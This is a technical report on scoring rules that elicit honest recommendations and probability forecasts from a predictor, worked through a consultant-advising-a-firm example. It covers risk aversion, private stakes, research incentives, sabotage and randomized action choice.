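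The consultant could hide the factory's 20 percent chance of a loss by attaching a forecast with a 90 percent chance of 3 million and a 10 percent chance of 8 million, which has the same expected profit of 3.5 million. This lie doesn't change the consultant's expected pay under a fixed share, but with the fine it costs the consultant an expected 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000.

The consultant can avoid the fine by putting the chance of a loss at one in a million. They also have no reason to exclude an outcome they consider impossible, because someone who lists every outcome as possible never pays the fine. Theorem 3.1 still applies to over-inclusive forecasts, so the firm cannot penalise them. The firm therefore learns something only when the consultant excludes an outcome. That could be enough for a bank that will lend only if its adviser rules out a loss.

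A fixed fine also does little to deter the consultant from falsely ruling out unlikely outcomes. If the consultant believes the chance of a loss is one in a thousand, the expected fine is only $50. An infinite penalty, like the one in the logarithmic rule, would deter the lie however small the chance.

### Expected utility at the top or bottom of the range

Theorem 3.1 leaves out actions whose expected utility equals the highest or lowest possible utility. If only one outcome has that utility, the expected utility already implies that this outcome is certain. There is more to elicit only if several outcomes tie for best or worst.

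With finite payments, the theorem seems to hold in these cases too. The argument below is this report's own and assumes that the principal has no private signal. Suppose selling out at home and selling out abroad are each worth 100, the maximum, and failure is worth 0. Suppose also that honestly forecasting that a sell-out at home is certain pays $10 more than honestly forecasting that a sell-out abroad is certain.

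Suppose a consultant knows that one project is certain to sell out abroad and that another will almost certainly sell out at home but has a tiny chance of failure. They can recommend the second project and claim that it is certain to sell out. If the payment after a failure is $100,000 lower, a chance of failure below one in 10,000 lowers their expected pay by less than $10. They therefore recommend the worse project, so the rule is not proper.

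Under a proper rule with finite payments, the two honest forecasts must therefore earn the same. The same comparison applies to any two distributions over the best outcomes, so the rest of the original proof holds.

Suppose outcomes A and B tie for worst, and an honest forecast of certain A earns $10 more than an honest forecast of certain B. If the action that leads to B gains a tiny chance of the best outcome, it becomes better than the action that leads to A, so its honest expected score must rise by at least $10. But the honest expected score is convex, so it cannot exceed the straight line between its values at certain B and at the certain best outcome. When the added chance is small enough, that line has risen by less than $10, so the supposed $10 difference is impossible.

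Oesterheld and Conitzer define payments as real numbers, so excluding extreme expected utilities appears unnecessary in their model. Frongillo and Kash also allow payments of minus infinity, which creates an exception at the top of the range.

For example, the principal could pay $100 per point of utility and add an optional certificate, available only if the forecast gives all its probability to outcomes worth 100. The certificate pays $200 times the forecast's Brier score if one of those outcomes occurs, and minus infinity otherwise. A predictor with any doubt will not take the certificate, so it has the same incentives as under an ordinary share. A predictor who is certain of selling out at home expects $10,200 from forecasting that, $10,100 from forecasting even odds of home and foreign sales, and $9,800 from forecasting foreign sales. The principal can thus strictly elicit the probabilities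 of the different best outcomes. If two actions both guarantee a best outcome, the predictor will favour the more predictable one, which does not harm the principal.

This exception has little practical use because nobody can collect an infinite penalty and few honest advisers are completely certain of success. The exception does not apply at the bottom of the range, because the argument there relies only on comparisons between the scores of honest forecasts.

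### When the expected utility determines the distribution

The proof also requires different distributions with the same expected utility. No such distributions exist when there are only two outcomes, so Oesterheld and Conitzer call their limiting results trivial in that case.

The same thing happens with more outcomes if both sides already know enough about the possible distributions. Suppose they know that every project has a 20 percent chance of losing 2 million. If p is the chance of earning 3 million, the expected profit in millions is

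0.2 × (−2) + 3p + 8(0.8 − p) = 6 − 5p.

A reported expected profit of 3.5 million then means that p is 50 percent, and the firm can work out the rest of the factory's forecast. Frongillo and Kash's theorem about scores for decisions applies to any set of possible beliefs, so it allows a restriction like this one.

The restriction has to hold for the predictor's actual beliefs, not just for its reports. Suppose a firm is offering a product to ten shops, each worth 10 points if it agrees to stock it. The firm assumes that the shops decide independently and all have the same chance of agreeing. When the consultant reports an expected utility of 60, the firm infers that each shop has a 60 percent chance of agreeing, and that the chance of all ten refusing is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01 percent.

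But the consultant may know that all ten shops belong to one chain, which will decide for all of them at once. The expected utility is still 60, and the consultant reports it honestly, but the chance of ten refusals is 40 percent. The payment rule has worked as designed, but the firm underestimates the risk because it assumed the shops would decide independently.

### A known gap between the best action and the rest

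A bonus for accuracy backfires when it outweighs the difference in value between two actions. If the principal knows that this difference is never small, it can choose a bonus too small to change the recommendation. Let the payment be

M · u(ω) + 2p(ω) − Σp²,

where u(ω) is the principal's utility, p is the forecast for the recommended action, and M is the number of points paid per unit of utility. The last two terms are the Brier rule.

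Suppose the expected utilities of different actions are either equal or at least δ apart. A predictor who recommends a worse action loses at least Mδ on the first term. The honest Brier score lies between 1/n, when all n outcomes are equally likely, and 1, when one outcome is certain, so the predictor can gain at most 1 − 1/n on the other terms. If

Mδ > 1 − 1/n,

recommending a worse action never pays. The Brier terms then strictly elicit the full distribution of the recommended action. If several actions tie for best, the predictor names the most predictable of them, which is still an honest recommendation.

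Boeken and colleagues prove a similar result in their Theorem 4. They scale the utility and a strictly proper score to between 0 and 1, assume that every two actions differ by more than Δ in expected utility, and pay the utility plus Δ times the score. The condition above is a variant derived for this report. It allows ties and permits a larger bonus because it uses the range of honest expected scores instead of the range of possible payments. With three outcomes, the Brier bonus can be almost three times as large as under their formula.

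In the firm example, suppose the consultant assigns only probabilities that are multiples of 10 percent. Moving 10 percent of probability from one result to the next changes the expected profit by $500,000, so the expected profits of any two projects are either equal or differ by at least $500,000. A consultant with a 1 percent share of the profit therefore loses at least $5,000 by recommending a worse project, so the Brier bonus must pay less than $5,000 ÷ (2/3) = $7,500 per point.

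At $7,000 per point, an honest consultant expects $35,000 + $2,660 = $37,660 from recommending the factory and $30,000 + $3,500 = $33,500 from recommending the product. Suppose they instead recommend a riskier project with the same expected profit as the factory. They believe its probabilities are 40, 10 and 50 percent, but they attach the factory's forecast. This misreport would cost them nothing under a plain share, but with the bonus it costs them an expected $1,680.

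Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal can assume such a gap when deciding whether to take a high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. This assumption can fail because the gap must be between the predictor's expected utilities, which can be close even when the possible outcomes are very different. For example, suppose a doctor has antidotes to two poisons, and the right one saves the patient while the wrong one does nothing. An adviser who thinks there is a 50.5 percent chance that the patient took the first poison gives the antidotes expected utilities of 0.505 and 0.495. To assume a larger gap, the doctor would have to know that the adviser clearly favors one antidote without knowing which one.

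### The same rule without a gap

If no gap exists, the rule is no longer proper, but it limits the damage. Let a be the action that the predictor recommends and a* the best action, and write B for the honest Brier score of each. The predictor prefers a only if

M · μ(a) + B(a) ≥ M · μ(a*) + B(a*).

Rearranging gives

μ(a*) − μ(a) ≤ (B(a) − B(a*)) / M ≤ (1 − 1/n) / M.

The principal therefore loses at most (1 − 1/n)/M in expected utility and learns the full distribution of the action it takes. With three outcomes and M = 100, the loss is at most 2/300, or about 0.0067. The loss is below 1/M for any number of outcomes.

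On a scale from 0 to 100 for the firm's results, a loss of $2 million is 0, a profit of $3 million is 50 and a profit of $8 million is 100. One point is worth $100,000, and the maximum loss at M = 100 is about $667 of expected profit. The loss comes close to this maximum when the best project makes the three results almost equally likely and a barely worse project is certain to earn $3 million.

But the consultant's incentive to be accurate also becomes small. The table assumes a 1 percent share, which pays $1,000 per point of utility. The last column shows how much the consultant loses in expectation by attaching the factory's forecast to the project with probabilities of 40, 10 and 50 percent.

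| Brier bonus per point | M | Most the firm can lose in expected profit | Cost of the false forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | $667 | $2.40 |
| $100 | 10 | $6,667 | $24 |
| $1,000 | 1 | $66,667 | $240 |
| $7,000 | 1/7 | $466,667 | $1,680 |

The firm must raise the share and the bonus together to strengthen the incentive without increasing the possible loss. To make the false forecast cost $240 at M = 100, it would have to give the consultant shares equal to the whole project.

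A different bonus would not remove this trade-off. The earlier example had three actions: a safe one that yields 50 for certain, an even gamble between 0 and 100, and a blend halfway between them. If a bonus on top of the 1 percent share makes the consultant lose t dollars whenever they describe the safe action or the gamble as the blend, then by the convexity argument the blend's honest bonus is at least t below the average of the other two. The consultant will therefore choose one of those two over a version of the blend that is better for the firm by up to about 100t dollars. The Brier bonus of $10 per point has t = $3.75, so any bonus with the same penalties could cost the firm about $375 in the worst case, compared with $667 for the Brier bonus.

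The bounds derived here imply that a principal can get the full forecast at little cost if a few dollars are enough to make the predictor careful.

Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a predictor who uses a second score only to break ties in the first. This predictor behaves as if M were infinite, but the ordering must apply to expected scores. Suppose a firm runs a contest among consultants, ranks them by the profit their projects actually earn, and breaks ties by forecast accuracy. With only three possible results, ties will be common. Each consultant cares only about the chance of winning, and may give up a little expected profit to do better in the tie-break.

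### Principals who care about more than the average

In Section 5 of their paper, Chen and colleagues allow much more general preferences, letting the principal rank outcome distributions in almost any way. They call a scoring rule a recommendation rule for those preferences if every report that maximises the predictor's expected score recommends something the principal would most prefer, given the predictor's beliefs.

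A function G represents the preferences, in the weak sense they use, if G(q) > G(p) whenever the principal strictly prefers q to p. They show in Theorem 5.3 that, with at least two actions, a recommendation rule exists if and only if some convex function with a subgradient at every point represents the preferences.

The principal builds the rule by putting G into the standard formula that turns a convex function into a scoring rule for forecasts. An honest forecast for an action with outcome distribution p then has an expected score of G(p), and no other forecast has a higher one. The predictor therefore recommends the action with the highest G, which is the one the principal wants.

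For the converse, let V(q) be the highest expected score available from an action with distribution q. V is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex. If no convex function represents the preferences, V doesn't either, and there must be distributions q₁ and q₂ where the principal strictly prefers q₂ but V(q₁) is at least as high as V(q₂). A predictor who believes that one action leads to q₁ and all the others lead to q₂ can then recommend the worse action without lowering its expected score.

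A principal who dislikes variance gives a simple example, worked out here. Let G(p) = μ − c × variance, where μ is the expected utility and c is a positive constant. This function is convex, and the formula turns into

S = y − c(y − m)²,

where m is the reported expected utility and y is the utility obtained. The squared-error penalty steers the predictor towards predictable projects. For a principal who maximises expected utility that was a fault, but here it is what the principal wants. With c = 0.01 and the 0–100 scale, the factory has an expected utility of 55 and a variance of 1,225, so it scores 42.75. A project certain to yield 50 scores 50, and both the firm and the consultant prefer it. The rule strictly elicits m but not the variance.

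A scoring rule may be unable to elicit the best action for a principal who likes variance. Suppose the principal ranks distributions by mean + 0.03 × variance. One action is certain to yield 0 and another is certain to yield 100, so the principal values them at 0 and 100. It values a coin toss between them at 50 + 0.03 × 2,500 = 125, so it prefers the toss to either action. But the predictor's highest expected score is convex in the outcome distribution, so the predictor never strictly prefers to recommend the toss.

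#### When the principal can elicit the full forecast

Chen and colleagues show in Corollary 5.5 that the full forecast can also be elicited if the function that represents the preferences is strictly convex. They describe this result as "not tight", but a short argument worked out for this report shows that, under their definitions, the condition is also necessary.

Suppose a rule strictly elicits both the best action and its forecast. If every action leads to the same distribution q, any recommendation is among the best, so the rule must give the forecast q a higher expected score than any other forecast. Since q could be any distribution, the rule is strictly proper in the ordinary sense, and its expected score under honest reporting is strictly convex. The proof of Theorem 5.3 shows that this expected score also represents the preferences, so the corollary's condition holds.

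A principal who maximises expected utility fails this condition when there are three or more outcomes, because a convex function that ranks actions correctly must be flat between the safe action and the even gamble. With two outcomes there is no such flat stretch. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, p² is strictly convex, ranks actions correctly, and gives the quadratic rule.

#### Where strictly convex preferences come from

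A principal may have convex preferences because it will use the forecast for something else. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes a decision maker who receives a probability forecast and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of any fixed decision is linear in the forecast, so the highest expected utility is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. The paper also restates a known equivalence, citing Savage, that every proper scoring rule arises from some such decision problem.

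In the firm's case, then, a plain share can elicit more than the best project. Suppose that, after choosing a project, the firm can prepare for one of the three results and gains 10 extra points if that result occurs. It prepares for whichever result the consultant calls most likely. Counting the preparation, the safe action is worth 60, and the even gamble and the blend are each worth 55. A consultant with a share of this total recommends the safe action, and the firm agrees. The consultant also has a strict incentive to name the most likely result correctly, because a mistake would waste the preparation. They have no incentive to give exact probabilities, because the firm would not use them.

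The firm learns more if it can adjust its preparation more finely. If it can divide its effort among the results in any proportions x, and gains 10 × (2x(ω) − Σx²) points when ω occurs, the best proportions are the true probabilities. Any error in the forecast then lowers both the firm's expected utility and the consultant's expected pay, so paying the consultant a share of the firm's utility is enough to strictly elicit the whole distribution.

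This does not contradict Theorem 3.1, which assumes that the principal's utility depends only on the outcome. Here it also depends on the forecast, because the forecast affects how the firm prepares. The firm must follow the forecast when it prepares, and the consultant's share must include what the firm gains or loses from the preparation.

### A utility function that the predictor does not know

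The predictor in the basic model knows what the principal wants. If it doesn't, the principal might take any action, so one might expect the predictor to have a strict incentive to forecast every action honestly. This is nearly right, by an argument worked out in this report.

Suppose the firm writes down its utility function, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and seals it in an envelope. The consultant then gives a full forecast for every project. The firm opens the envelope, takes the project with the highest expected utility according to the forecasts, and pays by the quadratic rule, 2my − m². Honesty maximises the consultant's expected pay for each utility function that might be in the envelope, and therefore also on average across them. The envelope matters because a firm that could choose its utility function afterwards would claim that the outcome had low utility, in order to pay less.

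Suppose the consultant thinks two utility functions are equally likely. A firm that cares about average profit assigns the three results utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. A firm that cares only about a big success assigns them 0, 0 and 1. Enlarging the factory has an expected utility of 0.55 under the first function and 0.3 under the second, while launching the product has 0.5 under both. If the consultant reports honestly, the first firm will enlarge the factory and the second will launch the product.

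If the consultant falsely calls the product a certain loss, the second firm enlarges the factory instead, and the consultant's expected pay falls from 0.5² = 0.25 to 0.3² = 0.09. When the firm was known to maximise profit, the same lie did not reduce the consultant's expected pay.

Two possible utility functions are too few to elicit all of the consultant's beliefs. Suppose the consultant believes the product's probabilities are 50, 0 and 50 percent but reports 45, 5 and 50 percent. The first firm would still choose the factory, and the second would still expect a utility of 0.5 from the product, so the consultant would lose nothing by lying.

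The consultant's uncertainty has to be much broader, giving positive probability to every small range of utility functions. If a project is the only best one under some utility function, it is also the only best one under all sufficiently similar functions. A false forecast for that project will give the wrong expected utility under almost all of them. The firm then either takes the project with a wrong estimate or takes a worse project, and the consultant loses either way. Utility functions to which the predictor gives probability zero create no incentive, as with signals it considers impossible.

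Even with unlimited uncertainty, the consultant can misreport the forecasts for some projects without lowering their expected pay. Suppose an overseas branch has probabilities of 35, 25 and 40 percent for the three results, exactly halfway between the forecasts for the factory and the product. Whatever the firm's utility function, the branch's expected utility is the average of the other two. The branch can therefore never be the only best project, so the firm never needs to choose it. One false report the consultant could give for the branch is 42.5, 12.5 and 45 percent, which is another mixture of the factory and product forecasts.

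The consultant cannot safely report just any false forecast for the branch. If the false forecast is not a mixture of the forecasts for the other projects, some utility function makes the branch look better than both of them, and the consultant expects to lose if that function is in the envelope. The firm therefore learns reliably that it can do without the branch as long as the factory and the product are both available. If one of them becomes unavailable, the firm may need the forecast for the branch, and that forecast may be wrong.

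## When the predictor is risk-averse, has its own stake or must work for its knowledge

The rules so far assume that the predictor maximises its average pay, has no interest of its own in the decision, already has its information, and can affect the outcome only through its advice. Few real advisers meet all four conditions. When one does not hold, the principal can usually adjust the rule to compensate, but the adjustment has drawbacks.

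### Risk aversion

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the predictor holds one share. One action yields 0.5 for certain. Another yields 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, so it is better for the principal. But if the predictor values money by its square root, the safe action is worth √0.5 ≈ 0.71 to it and the gamble only 0.6 × √1 = 0.6, so it recommends the safe action.

A larger share doesn't help, because it raises both values in the same proportion, but other wealth does. If the predictor also has savings of 0.25, and its utility is the square root of its total wealth, the gamble is worth 0.871 to it and the safe action 0.866. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that risk neutrality is a reasonable assumption for small rewards, though a closer choice would require more savings.

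Risk aversion also distorts the estimate. If the principal pays (1 + 2my − m²)/2, which is the quadratic rule rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a predictor with square-root utility and no savings who recommends the gamble reports about 0.50 instead of 0.60, because a lower report means holding fewer shares. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, risk-averse forecasters move their reports towards the middle. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes the chance of success is 75 percent. An honest forecast pays 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, while reporting 50 percent pays 75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst takes the certain 75.

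If the principal knows how the predictor values money, it can adjust the payments to cancel the effect of risk aversion. For the square-root predictor with no savings, it pays the square of the score, so that the predictor values each payment at exactly the score. Liu and Saona work out the corresponding adjustment for exponential utility, under which savings make no difference. But a principal rarely knows the predictor's attitude to risk, and Liu and Saona also show that a rule that is proper for every degree of exponential risk aversion can do little more than pay a fixed higher amount when the outcome that the predictor called more likely occurs.

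### Payment in lottery tickets

The principal can avoid the problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. After observing y, it calculates

π = (1 + 2my − m²)/2,

draws a random number between 0 and 1, and pays the prize if the number is below π. Adding 1 and halving keeps π between 0 and 1 for every report and result.

A predictor who recommends an action worth μ and reports m has an overall chance of winning of

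(1 + μ² − (m − μ)²)/2.

The only possible payments are the prize and nothing, so any predictor who wants the prize and maximises expected utility will maximise the chance of winning it. An honest predictor wins with probability 0.68 after recommending the gamble and 0.625 after recommending the safe action, so even a very risk-averse predictor recommends the gamble.

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, apply this idea to forecasts by paying the prize when a measure of the forecaster's error is below a random number. Both sides must trust the random draw, and the incentives can be weak. Suppose the firm's scale sets a loss of $2 million at 0 and a profit of $8 million at 1. The consultant's chance of winning is then 65.1 percent with the factory and 62.5 percent with the product, and misstating the expected profit by $1 million lowers the chance by only half a percentage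 point.

The prize must also be worth the same to the predictor whatever the outcome. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) lists this as the one assumption that lottery payment still needs, though it notes a debate over whether people combine the two stages of chance correctly. A consultant who expects to lose other clients if the project fails may value the prize more after a failure, and would then care about more than the chance of winning.

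The experimental evidence on lottery payment is mixed. Hossain and Okui found that it produced more accurate probability reports than the quadratic rule. However, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that participants misreported more often when they were told about the incentives, and that their errors were biased towards the centre. When participants simply chose among the lotteries on offer, most did not choose the one theory predicts. In a 2020 working paper on these experiments, Danz and colleagues reported error rates above 40 percent with transparent incentives, and only 15 percent of participants were consistently truthful. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the data and confirmed the bias towards the centre.

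In an online study, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared lottery methods with simply asking people what they believed. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the theoretical advantages of the lottery methods did not always produce better data.

These experiments tested probability forecasts, not recommendations. A professional adviser or a computer program that can calculate π should be less prone to such errors. But a principal dealing with ordinary people probably shouldn't rely on the formula alone, and might do better to tell them plainly that honesty gives the best chance of winning.

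### A predictor with its own stake

Suppose the consultant will get a follow-up contract, worth $20,000 to the consultant, if the firm launches the product. With a 1 percent share, the consultant expects $35,000 from the factory and $30,000 + $20,000 from the product, and so recommends the product. The factory is worth $500,000 more to the firm, so the share must exceed $20,000 ÷ $500,000, or 4 percent, for the consultant to recommend the factory.

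A predictor who gains b from a worse action will still recommend the best one if its share c, multiplied by the difference in expected utility between the two actions, exceeds b. No fixed share guarantees this for every belief, because the difference can be arbitrarily small. But the principal's loss in expected utility is at most b/c, which is $400,000 if b is $20,000 and the share is 5 percent.

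If the firm knows about the follow-up contract, it can deduct $20,000 from the consultant's pay whenever it launches the product. The deduction cancels the private gain, so the consultant's total reward is again the ordinary score.

Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), develops this idea into a general theory of compensation rules. In one of his examples, a division head forecasts demand for a new product, which the company develops if the forecast is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent and development is worth $20,000 to the division head. If the company pays $100,000 per point of Brier score, overstating the chance of high demand by d costs her an expected $200,000 × d². She will therefore exaggerate whenever she believes the chance is between about 18 and 50 percent.

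Boutilier proves that a compensation rule is proper exactly when it equals a proper scoring rule minus the expert's own benefit from the decision taken. The division head must also be willing to take part, since she might prefer to say nothing and hope that the company develops the product anyway. The cheapest rule that always makes taking part worthwhile pays her $20,000 if the company abandons the product and nothing if it goes ahead. This removes her reason to lie but doesn't reward accuracy, so the company would have to add a scoring rule.

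The principal must know the expert's benefit from each decision, and under each outcome if the benefit varies by outcome, but the expert doesn't have to know the decision threshold in advance, as long as she can check afterwards which decision the company took. If the company's deduction is wrong by up to $2,000, she will exaggerate by at most 10 percentage points, because a larger lie would cost her more than $2,000. Such a lie changes the decision only when her true belief is close to the threshold, where the company has little to lose. Boutilier therefore recommends making the penalties for misreporting steepest around the thresholds, especially where the wrong decision is costly.

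In his model, demand does not depend on what the company decides, and the company can observe it either way, so any convex function can supply the scoring rule. The firm choosing between a factory and a product sees only the result of the project it carries out. It can likewise pay S(m, y) minus the consultant's private benefit, but F must still be nondecreasing.

### Stakes that the principal does not know

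The principal's task is much harder when only the predictor knows the stake. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, considers a manager who forecasts demand before a firm decides whether to expand, and who may value expansion for its own sake. Suppose the manager could have either of two different stakes and, with either one, could hold any belief about demand. Cowgill proves that if the firm asks only for the forecast and wants both kinds of manager to report honestly, its decision cannot depend on the forecast, however close the two stakes are.

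This follows from the graph of an honest manager's expected reward against their belief that demand will be high. The graph's slope is the difference between the payments after high and low demand. Both kinds of manager face the same payments for the same forecast, so their curves have the same slope everywhere and are a constant distance apart. That distance is the difference between their stakes multiplied by the probability that the firm expands, so this probability must be the same for every forecast.

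The firm can avoid this problem by asking the manager to report the stake as well as the forecast. Its decision then depends partly on how much the manager wants to expand, and it may have to pay the manager extra to report truthfully.

It can also accept some distortion. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study advisers who forecast the chance of a flood while a city decides how much to spend on barriers. They prove that no finite budget removes all manipulation when the advisers have their own stakes. In their example, the smallest distortion the city can guarantee halves when the budget doubles and quadruples when spending becomes twice as responsive to the forecasts.

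Bribes are easier to deal with. If a construction company that profits from the barriers might bribe the predictor, the city can get honest forecasts with a budget large enough that a successful bribe would cost the company more than it would gain.

### Paying for research

Suppose the consultant can do the customer survey themselves before giving advice. As before, the product would earn 5 million after a strong result and nothing after a weak one, while the factory would earn 3.5 million either way. The survey raises the firm's expected profit from 3.5 to 4.4 million. A consultant with a 1 percent share gains 1 percent of that improvement, or $9,000, and will do the survey only if it costs them less than that. If the survey costs $50,000, the share must exceed 5.6 percent. A fixed share pays for information in proportion to its value to the principal, but the proportion may be very small.

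At the extreme, the firm could sell the consultant the whole profit for a fixed fee. The consultant would then do any research worth more than it costs. *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (Braverman and Oshri, 2014) applies this principle to forecasts of events that nobody influences. The principal offers a contract whose expected payment equals the value of the forecast to the principal, minus a fee. Experts bid the fee they would pay, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The principal does as well as if it employed the second-best expert directly, even though it doesn't know anyone's research costs.

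The winning expert bears all the risk, so risk aversion is a problem again. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Buying Opinions*, find that the principal can get the ideal amount of learning from a risk-neutral adviser if learning is cheap enough, the principal doesn't ask for too much of it, or the penalties can be large. Liu and Saona explain that the principal cannot get the ideal amount from a risk-averse adviser, because inducing the adviser to learn exposes them to risk.

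#### Learning that changes no decision

A strictly convex F also rewards learning that doesn't change the recommendation. Suppose the factory is equally likely to earn 2 or 5 million, a study could show which, and the firm's only alternative would earn 1 million. The firm will build the factory either way, so a consultant with a fixed share gains nothing from the study. With F(m) = m² on the 0–1 scale, the study raises the consultant's expected score from 0.55² = 0.3025 to 0.325, the average of 0.4² and 0.7².

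The firm may want to pay for this research if it needs a better estimate to arrange a loan, but otherwise it cannot use the research.

#### Pay does not follow surprise

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that paying advisers according to how much they change the principal's mind, as prediction markets do, conflicts with eliciting honest advice. Suppose the firm already expects the factory to be best and to earn 3.5 million. One consultant confirms this. Another discovers that the factory would earn nothing, but that the product would earn 3.5 million. To elicit honest advice, the firm must give both the same expected pay, F(3.5), even though only the second changes its decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the point for groups of experts, but it applies equally to a single expert advising a principal who already has an opinion.

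The only solution they see is to base the reward on what the information was expected to be worth before anyone knew what it would be. The principal could set the number of shares, or a fixed fee, based on how much it would pay to learn what the expert knows. To do that, it has to know what kind of evidence the expert has or will collect.

Subtracting a constant from the payment partly solves the problem. If the firm deducts F(3.5) whatever happens, a consultant who shares the firm's opinion and learns nothing expects to earn zero, while one who plans to do research expects to earn exactly what the research adds to their score. But a consultant who finds that both projects are poor expects a loss, so they must sign the contract before starting the research.

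### Rules designed to reward research

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, look for the rule that gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to do research when payments must stay within fixed limits. The forecaster can either make an effort and refine an estimate or do nothing. For a single quantity, the best rule makes the expected score from honest reporting a V-shaped function of the forecaster's estimate, with its tip at the estimate that everybody starts with. Any move away from that starting estimate is therefore rewarded as much as the limits allow. To design this rule, the principal needs to know only the starting estimate, not what the research might reveal. The quadratic rule can be arbitrarily far from the optimum in a particular case, but it is within a constant factor of the best single rule for a principal who doesn't know the starting estimate.

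A V-shaped rule is unsuitable for recommendations because its left arm pays more for worse actions, but the principal can flatten that arm. For example, with a starting estimate of 0.55 and payments between $0 and $100,000, the principal can let the consultant choose between 1 percent of the gain over the worst possible result and a guaranteed $55,000. The table shows how much the consultant expects to gain from research under this rule and two others with the same payment limits.

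| Payment rule | Gain from the survey, which can change the decision | Gain from the factory study, which cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent share | $9,000 | $0 |
| Quadratic rule | $5,625 | $1,125 |
| Choice of share or $55,000 | $9,000 | $7,500 |

For research that can change the decision, the plain share works as well here as the more elaborate rule. Offering the choice rewards pure estimation better, but a consultant who takes the $55,000 no longer cares which project the firm chooses, so the firm would have to attach a small share to that option too.

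Other papers change the adviser or the objective. Liu and Saona find that, for a forecaster with exponential utility and two possible outcomes, the best rule again has a single bend at the starting belief, and its payments depend only on that belief and the degree of risk aversion. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, look for the cheapest payment that gets an agent to gather information, given that the agent can never owe money. Keppo and Li (2025), in *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, study an agent who investigates an investment and then recommends for or against it, which is closer to the firm's problem. In their model, the principal may choose less precise research to save on commission.

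### Sabotage and short positions

An adviser may also be able to affect the outcome after giving advice. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that an internal market on whether a product will be released successfully may encourage sabotage. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives nobody a reason to take actions that harm the principal, and they characterise the proper scoring rules with this property.

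Suppose an employee believes that the chance of an on-time release is 30 percent. Under the Brier rule, reporting this honestly gives them an expected score of 0.58, but if they can secretly guarantee a delay, they can forecast it with certainty and score 1. Under S(m, y) = 2my − m², with y = 1 for an on-time release, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.09, and causing a delay lowers their highest possible score to 0. Once they have reported 30 percent, their score is also 0.6 higher if the release is on time than if it is late. Any rule that gives the predictor a non-negative number of shares likewise gives them some reason to help the project succeed, whereas a negative number would let them gain from every setback.

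Traders can end up with short positions even when no single score rewards sabotage. In a market where traders earn the difference between the new forecast's score and the old one's, an employee who lowers the forecast of on-time completion from 80 to 30 percent holds 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 shares and profits from a delay. The principal can prevent this by paying each employee a full score of their own, but the cost grows with the number of employees. Shi and colleagues prove that with n agents, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost on the order of n times as much as one that ignores sabotage.

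The predictor's outside investments also affect their incentives. If the consultant has a 1 percent share from the firm but has bet three times as much against it elsewhere, they gain when the project fails. The firm has to ban such bets or learn about them, as with any other private stake.

### Tampering with the measured result

Shares pay the predictor according to the result that the principal measures, which may differ from the utility the principal obtains. Random measurement errors that average zero for every action don't distort a risk-neutral predictor's incentives, because the payment increases linearly with y. Errors that the predictor can influence are much more serious.

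Suppose the consultant's own software will track sales of the product, and they could use it to make the product's profit look $1 million higher than it is. They could not do this for the factory. The product's expected measured profit is then $4 million, against $3.5 million for the factory, so they recommend the product and report an expected profit of $4 million. The measured results will match this report on average. The firm loses an expected $500,000 by choosing the wrong project, and the consultant's payment does not reflect this loss because it is calculated from the same false figures.

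A larger share of the profit helps to outweigh a private stake and pay for research, but it also increases the consultant's reward for inventing profit. At 1 percent, the false million brings the consultant $10,000, and at 5 percent it brings $50,000. If an audit has a 10 percent chance of exposing the fraud, the penalty needed to deter it is more than $100,000 in the first case and more than $500,000 in the second. A firm that wants to give its consultant a large share should first have someone else measure the profit.

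## Learning more by choosing at random or scoring against a proxy

If the firm needs a fallback in case it cannot get planning permission for the factory, and also wants to know how risky each project is, it needs a full forecast for every project. A single predictor has no strict incentive to provide one as long as the firm always takes the project that looks best and pays according to that project's result. The firm can relax either condition, by sometimes choosing a project at random or by scoring the forecasts against something other than the result.

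### Dividing the score by the chance of the action

Chen and colleagues show how to make random choice work. The consultant gives a forecast p_a for every project a. The firm then gives each project a positive chance R(a), draws one, carries it out, and pays

S(p_a, ω) / R(a),

where S is any strictly proper scoring rule for forecasts and ω is the result. If the consultant's true beliefs are q_a, their expected pay is

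Σ_a R(a) × Σ_ω q_a(ω) × S(p_a, ω) / R(a) = Σ_a Σ_ω q_a(ω) S(p_a, ω).

The chances cancel, leaving a sum of ordinary expected scores, one for each project, as if the firm were going to carry out all of them. Each score is highest when p_a = q_a, so the rule strictly elicits every forecast. Because the chances cancel whatever their values, they can depend on the report, and the consultant still gains nothing by steering the firm towards a predictable project.

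Chen and colleagues compare the firm to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant divides the mark by that chance, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked every question.

Boeken and colleagues prove that without the division, ordinary scoring rules can reward false forecasts even when every action has a positive chance of being chosen. If the firm takes the favoured project 98 percent of the time and pays by the plain Brier rule, the consultant's pay still depends mostly on how predictable that project is.

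### Two projects at 1 percent each

Let the firm choose between the factory, the product and the overseas branch from the earlier example, with probabilities of 35, 25 and 40 percent for the three results and an expected profit of 3.25 million. The firm takes the project with the highest forecast profit 98 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time. Compared with always enlarging the factory, this costs it an expected

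0.01 × $500,000 + 0.01 × $250,000 = $7,500.

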